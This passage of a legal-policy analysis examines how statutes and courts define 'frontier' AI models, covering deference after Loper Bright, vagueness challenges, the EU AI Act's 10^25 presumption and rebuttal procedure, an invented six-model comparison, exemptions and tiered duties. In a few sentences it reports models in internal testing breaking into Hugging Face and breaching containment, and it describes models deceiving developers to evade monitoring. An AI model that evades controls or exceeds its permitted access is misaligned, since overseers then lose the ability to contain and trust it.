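| Nothing about who defines the term | "Broad data set" in the federal FRONTIER Act, a pending bill | What the term means, with the agency's view as advice |
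| A flexible word | Power plant rules, if the Environmental Protection Agency finds them "appropriate and necessary" | Whether the agency stayed within the word's limits and gave sound reasons |
| An express power to define | A "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations | Whether the definition stays within the power granted and rests on sound reasons |

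The FRONTIER Act would expressly empower a Commerce Department official to set criteria for "substantial modification". A court could uphold those criteria even if it would have chosen different ones. If the same official published a view on the meaning of "broad data set", the court could consider that view but reject it. The official might well know more about training data than the judge does, but a court no longer has to accept the official's view because of expertise alone.

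*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on administrative procedure, so it does not control whether state courts defer to state agencies, which depends on each state's own rules. A state's highest court has final authority to interpret any frontier AI law the state passes. In the EU, the Court of Justice has that authority over the AI Act, so the European Commission's guidelines can't settle what a general-purpose model is.

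### When agency guidance does not protect a company

Even a formal agency ruling may not settle what a definition means. The Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025) concerned the TCPA's limits on advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". McKesson, a health care company, had sent unsolicited faxes to medical practices. Some received them on ordinary fax machines, and others by email or through a website.

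The trial court let the recipients sue together as a class. Months later, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not a telephone facsimile machine, in response to a request from a company not involved in the case. The trial court considered itself bound by that ruling and broke up the class, which left McLaughlin with $6,000, or $500 for each of 12 faxes.

The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. The Hobbs Act, which governs challenges to FCC orders, gives parties 60 days to challenge an order in an appeals court, but it does not expressly prevent them from disputing the agency's interpretation later. When a statute does not expressly rule out such later disputes, a trial court in an enforcement case must interpret the law itself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether an online service counts as a fax machine.

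*Loper Bright* concerned how much weight courts give an agency's reading of a statute when they review the agency's action. *McLaughlin* extended courts' independence in interpreting the statute to later lawsuits between private parties. A company can therefore lose despite following a favorable agency ruling, if a judge reads the statute differently, and can contest an unfavorable one when somebody sues.

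Congress can, however, bar courts from reviewing an agency's action in enforcement cases, as the Clean Water Act does after giving challengers 120 days. A similar clause in an AI statute would give developers a definition they could rely on, but it would be hard on a start-up founded two years after the deadline, which would have had no chance to object. The *McLaughlin* majority thought it unfair to make every potentially affected party sue within 60 days or lose the argument, and that concern is stronger in an industry where companies come and go so quickly.

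### How unclear is too unclear

A court can also strike a definition down. Under the U.S. Constitution's due process guarantee, a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it however they like. Judges are strictest with criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. They give more leeway to civil rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and can often ask the regulator what a term means. A law is also more likely to survive if it requires that the defendant acted knowingly, as in *McFadden*, the bath salts case.

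A developer that trains a chatbot on much of the public internet has clearly used a "broad data set", and a party whose conduct is clearly covered generally cannot argue that the phrase is too vague for someone else. The developer of a huge protein model would have a better claim, because its data is less clearly broad. But a court would probably read the phrase narrowly rather than strike it down, because the penalties are civil and any developer that can afford 10^26 operations can also afford legal advice.

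**"Materially contribute".** California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The best precedent for a vagueness challenge is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that pose a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court found the clause too vague because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and then guess how risky it was. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes developers guess about a disaster that has never happened.

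Two differences weaken the comparison with *Johnson*. That case involved long prison terms, while SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it. The Court also said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did, and a developer under SB 53 assesses its own model, which it can test. The definition leaves a lot of room for judgment, but probably not enough to make it unconstitutionally vague.

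Executive Order 14409 uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which AI models are "covered frontier models." A developer would have a weak due process claim against this secret threshold, because the program is voluntary and the label imposes no duty or penalty. Due process protects people from losing life, liberty or property, and the label alone takes none of these from a developer. A law that punished developers for crossing a secret threshold would be much more vulnerable. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court held that even advisory sentencing guidelines cannot be challenged as vague, because they guide a judge's discretion without fixing the sentence. A developer's claim would be weaker than the one rejected in *Beckles*, which at least concerned a criminal sentence.

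It would become stronger if the government used the label to block a release or deny a contract. The government might still be able to keep the score secret if it notified the developer individually before any duty began. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. A developer might similarly learn that its model had crossed the threshold and get a chance to respond, without learning the score.

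### No ruling yet on a frontier model

As of early December 2026, no court or enforcement agency appears to have interpreted a frontier-model definition from California, New York, Illinois or the EU in a particular case. They have had little time to do so. California's act, the first of the state laws to take effect, has applied only since January, and the European Commission could not fine developers until August. The Commission's guidelines interpret the AI Act's definitions, but they do not decide a case.

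Early disputes are unlikely to be about the 10^26 threshold, because the leading laboratories' largest models are well above it and these companies have publicly accepted that such laws apply to them. A case against one of them would more likely concern the definitions of terms used in a developer's duties. In California, for example, a developer must report a "critical safety incident". This includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

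In July, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into Hugging Face. If an incident like this reached a court, the parties could argue about whether the models deceived the developer, whether the test was designed to elicit what they did, and how much the risk had increased.

Among the words that decide *who* is covered, "trained" and "the person has used" are the most likely to cause disputes, because far more companies fine-tune large open models than build giant protein models. Disputes over "broad data set" would come later, when a specialized model passes 10^26 operations. In the EU, the first dispute may be over "high-impact capabilities", because a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can ask the Commission to accept that the model lacks them and can challenge a refusal in court.

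### Who can bring a case

The TCPA, the VPPA and BIPA have so much case law because the people they protect can sue. In *McLaughlin*, the Supreme Court attributed the large number of fax cases to a combination of private suits, minimum damages for each violation, class actions and how quickly a business can send mass faxes. At $500 per fax, a business that faxes an advertisement to 10,000 offices could owe $5 million, so lawyers on both sides have good reason to dispute the wording of a definition.

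Potential liability affects how courts read definitions. The *Duguid* Court expressed concern that ordinary phone owners might be liable, and the Ninth Circuit worried about Meta's liability when it read BIPA narrowly. When a broad reading would make a common practice ruinously expensive, judges have a reason to prefer a narrow one. That narrow reading then also applies to companies whose conduct is much worse.

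Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's frontier AI act, up to $1 million per violation. An attorney general can ignore a harmless model that falls within the definition, so an overly broad definition does less harm. But officials bring few cases and often settle them. Texas's biometric law had been in force for over a decade before the state first sued under it, in 2022. Meta, the defendant, settled before trial in 2024 for $1.4 billion. The settlement showed other companies the risk of being sued under the law but did little to clarify what its definitions cover.

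A court may still interpret a frontier-model definition even if no attorney general brings a case. A developer could sue to block a law before anyone enforces it, perhaps arguing that it is too vague. In California, certain employees of a frontier developer can also sue over retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk. If the employer denied that it was a frontier developer, a judge would have to decide what the term means.

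## Combining tests: presumptions, exemptions and tiers

A court can settle what a definition's words mean, but it can't fix a poor proxy. A legislature can reduce misclassification by using more than one test. Compute, revenue and capability tests each misclassify some models, but not all the same ones, so a second test can correct some of the first one's errors.

### What each test is good at

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names, suggest four criteria for choosing a definition: how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is and how flexible it is. Clarity includes how quickly a regulator can resolve doubts. A proxy is flexible if it stays accurate over time or is at least easy to update.

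They find compute thresholds clear, because most developers are far enough from the threshold to know whether they are above it. Capability evaluations track risk more closely and adapt better to new technology, but they are harder to carry out. They recommend using the two tests together because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Training compute is easier to circumvent than they claim, because a developer slightly above a threshold can trim its training run by a few percent. They also concede that distillation is a real obstacle.

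*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the state's working group, similarly advises against using training compute alone. If legislators use it at all, it may work best as "an initial filter" that identifies, with little effort, the developers who deserve a closer look. Starting with compute follows the order in which the facts become available, since compute is known before training, evaluation results once the model exists, and effects on the public only after release.

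Using compute as a filter also answers the objection that nobody knows which models need testing until someone has tested them. But a filter can only exclude models from testing, so a dangerous model below the compute threshold is not given the evaluation that would have revealed the danger.

### "And" and "or"

Whether a law joins two tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as the tests themselves. Suppose two tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

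| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 10% |
| Both tests ("and") | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| At least one test ("or") | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

Requiring a model to meet a second condition can never catch more dangerous models, and letting it qualify under either condition can never flag fewer harmless ones. The size of these effects depends on whether the tests are independent, and compute and revenue probably are not. Companies with little money tend to train smaller models, so a dangerous model from a tiny firm will often fall below both thresholds. Combining compute with an evaluation works better because the two tests fail for different reasons.

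The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models that met either a compute threshold or a clause on similar performance. Later that year, the bill kept the compute threshold but replaced the performance clause with a $100 million cost condition, and a model had to meet both tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the performance clause guarded against under-inclusion, while the cost condition guarded against over-inclusion.

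The cost condition excluded nothing at first, because a training run at the compute threshold cost about $112 million, above the $100 million cutoff. It would soon have started to exempt models just above the compute threshold, since that required only an 11% fall in prices.

### The EU procedure, step by step

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model falls in the top tier if either it has high-impact capabilities or the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 operations creates a rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities, so the Act treats the model as having them unless the provider proves otherwise.

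The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure as amended in 2026:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the top tier.
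4. The Commission may also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
5. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.
6. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

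The compute threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Above 10^25 operations, the provider has to show that its model is safe enough to stay out of the top tier. Below that, the Commission has to show that the model belongs there. If the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has the burden loses. This is reasonable because the developer of a very large model usually has the best evidence and plenty of money. It is harder on a start-up that has spent $11 million on a run of 10^25 operations and now has to pay for convincing evaluations too.

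The duty to notify the Commission applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, even one trained with far fewer than the threshold of 10^25 operations. A small firm must therefore report a distilled model that matches the most advanced ones. Few small firms are likely to run the tests needed to discover this, and fewer still to report the result. The Commission can designate an unreported model, but only once it learns of the model.

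Annex XIII allows this designation but makes it awkward. The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach, measured partly by whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A small dangerous model looks unremarkable on nearly all of these, and a model that people download may have no registered users, so the case for designation would rest almost entirely on evaluations. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria", which leaves room for one very bad test result to outweigh everything else.

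Article 52 also has two gaps that affect harmless models. It sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider's arguments, and it gives a right to reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. A provider whose rebuttal fails therefore has no express right to try again, even if later tests support its case.

### What the Commission has done so far

As of early December 2026, no official record of a successful rebuttal or a designation appears to be public. A successful rebuttal would keep a model off the Commission's list, so outsiders might not learn of it. The scientific panel has existed only since June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, but it mentions no formal alert.

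The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers in the top tier got extra questions about their additional duties, so the classification already makes a practical difference.

The evaluation unit's capacity may be the main constraint. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its staff at 36 people. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations a year earlier, so many contested cases at once would take up much of the unit's time.

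The unit also gets much of its evidence from the companies it is judging. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) observes that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. A provider that wants to rebut the presumption has an incentive to stop testing early. Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations, so it doesn't have to accept a favorable result, but it needs staff to check one properly.

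### Six invented models under four rules

The six models below are invented. Revenue and spending figures are annual, and all revenue comes from AI. "Missed" means a rule leaves out a dangerous model, and "false alarm" means it covers a harmless one. The last column assumes that every evaluation is correct and that the Commission acts on it.

| Model | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500m revenue | 10^25 FLOP and either $500m revenue or $1bn research spending | 10^25 FLOP presumption, with rebuttal and designation |
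|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $20bn revenue, dangerous | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **B:** 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $0.1bn revenue, $2bn research spending, dangerous | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| **C:** 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $5bn revenue, dangerous | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| **D:** 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $1bn revenue, harmless | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Left out after rebuttal |
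| **E:** 5 × 10^24 FLOP, distilled, tiny firm, dangerous | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered by designation |
| **F:** 10^24 FLOP, tiny firm, harmless | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| **Misses** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **False alarms** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding "and $500 million in revenue" to the first rule makes it less accurate on these six models. The rule then misses B, whose developer spends heavily but sells little, and still raises a false alarm on D, whose developer has $1 billion in revenue. A revenue condition removes false alarms only when the harmless models come from companies with low revenue.

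The third rule's lower compute threshold brings in C, and its alternative spending test brings back B. The rule still can't cover E, because "and" requires every model to pass the compute threshold.

The perfect score in the last column depends entirely on the evaluations. If the Commission accepted no rebuttals and designated no models, the rule would be a plain 10^25 threshold, with one miss (E) and one false alarm (D). If every provider filed a rebuttal and the Commission accepted them all and designated no models, the same rule would miss all four dangerous models.

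The totals also depend on which models are in the table. A bare threshold of 3 × 10^24 would catch all four dangerous models here with only one false alarm. It would also cover many harmless models outside the table, which has only one small harmless model, and that one falls below the threshold. The totals show how the rules treat different kinds of developer, but not how common each kind is. They also weight a miss and a false alarm equally, although missing a model that can help build a weapon is usually far worse than making the developer of a harmless one file a report.

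### Exemptions

An exemption removes a whole category from a law's scope, regardless of the results of the other tests. Arnold and Bernardo recommend considering exemptions because disputes about a threshold often concern one group, such as start-ups, and changing the threshold for everyone is a clumsy way to help that group. However, the exempt category may also include dangerous models.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. This lets a university group run an experiment without compliance work. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were also unreleased and in internal testing. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the exclusion creates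 a regulatory gap for unreleased models.

Others read the Act more broadly. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but thinks future incidents might not be.

The notification procedure somewhat supports the wider reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. A duty to notify at that point would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models still in development. The exclusion may therefore cover only models that a developer uses for experiments, not ones it plans to sell. It would still be unclear whether the Act covers a powerful model that a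 laboratory uses only for its own research, which is one of the more worrying cases. A drafter could resolve this by limiting the research exemption to experiments below a stated amount of compute.

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. This is better than the White House's reported framework, which excludes open models altogether. Once weights have been downloaded, anyone can remove the model's safeguards and nobody can recall the weights, so open release is a poor reason to exempt a dangerous model.

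Arnold and Bernardo would generally exempt open models but allow restrictions when the evidence is strong. A regulator would have to show that open models materially increase a specific risk, that milder measures would not be enough, and that the restriction is narrow. This protects open developers well, but the evidence may emerge after the weights are public, and a restriction would then help only with later releases.

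BIPA's health care exclusion covers nurses' fingerprints even though HIPAA, the law it refers to, protects patients rather than staff. An exemption that relies on another law should apply only where that law deals with the same risk. For example, an AI statute might exempt models used in medicine because another agency already reviews medical devices. That agency would check whether a diagnostic product was safe for patients, but it might never check whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen.

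A July 2026 model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, excludes AI models that are exclusively for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment". The environment condition is important because finding software flaws and designing proteins are both arguably single tasks, and either could be dangerous if nothing restricted where the model operates.

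An exemption can also come later, once there is evidence about a particular model. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some duties if it has gone out of use, or if it has been deployed for months without materially contributing to a specific risk. The first condition is sensible as long as no copies remain in circulation. The second works for common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. For example, a model with a 2% chance per year of contributing to a disaster has about a 99% chance of not doing so in its first six months.

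*Legal Considerations* describes a related idea in the Toxic Substances Control Act, a federal law with stricter rules for any substance not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of existing chemicals. An AI law could likewise drop models from the frontier category once regulators understood them. That would suit a law meant to guard against surprises, but a model that helps people make weapons can still do harm after regulators understand how it helps them.

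### Tiered duties

Many laws vary their duties by size or reach. Bommasani and colleagues cite U.S. banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which get closer supervision, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Tiers reduce the consequences of misclassification, though they don't make classification more accurate.

Suppose a frontier law's full duties cost $5 million a year. Under a single-tier law, the developer of harmless model D pays the full amount with no safety benefit. Under a tiered law that requires a $50,000 notification and a $500,000 evaluation, and adds the remaining duties only if the evaluation finds a dangerous ability, the developer pays $550,000, or 11% as much.

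Tiers also make misses less serious. The table counts B as missed under the rule that combines 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue. But in New York, which uses those two numbers, B's developer would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it released the model. The state would know that the developer existed and learn about some problems, though it would not get a safety framework.

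The EU's upper tier adds requirements for model evaluations, risk mitigation, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Brundage and colleagues propose tiers for audits too. Frontier developers in general would be audited at the level of today's best practice, and those closest to the state of the art would move to a deeper audit, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements.

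Smaller cost increases between tiers also weaken the incentive to avoid the law. A developer might trim its training run to save $5 million a year, but is unlikely to do so to save $50,000. This benefit disappears if nearly all the cost comes with the top tier, because the large increase has then only moved to a different threshold. Tiers also don't help with model E unless the lowest tier covers it.

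### The price of extra layers

Every condition in a definition is something a party can dispute. To show that a company is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, the attorney general may have to prove that the model had a broad data set, general output and a wide range of tasks, that training took more than 10^26 operations, and that revenue exceeded $500 million. If the state had a 90% chance of winning on each of these five points, and the points were independent, its chance of winning on all five would be:

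0.9^5 ≈ 59%

The maker of a leading chatbot would not seriously dispute most of these points, so the calculation matters more for unusual models and companies. Tests joined by "or" have the opposite effect, because a company falls outside the law only if it meets none of them.

Even a short phrase can be disputed for years. *Legal Considerations* cites a federal energy law that regulates any "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined the term to include motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court deferred to the department's reading and upheld it. Courts no longer have to defer in this way. A definition with a presumption, a rebuttal standard and several exemptions contains many more phrases that could be disputed.

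Layered rules also take time to apply. If Congress leaves the details of an AI definition to an agency, collecting and answering public comments can take from several months to several years, and White House review of a major rule typically adds several more months. An agency can sometimes skip steps for good cause, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did for part of its October 2023 chip rule. In the EU, a 2026 regulation adds rules on opening and closing proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission must also let a provider respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. This protects companies from hasty decisions, but a dangerous model can remain in use while the case continues.

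Layers can also conflict, particularly when a legislature adds them to an older statute. Montana's neural data amendment may cover almost no one because it kept an "entity" definition written for genetic testing companies.

The rules become even more complex when each government combines the tests differently. The Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further. The differences already affect Model C, whose developer has no frontier duties for it in California, New York or Illinois because training took only 4 × 10^25 operations. If the developer offers the same model in Europe, it must notify the Commission and either accept the top tier's duties or prove that the model doesn't belong in that tier.
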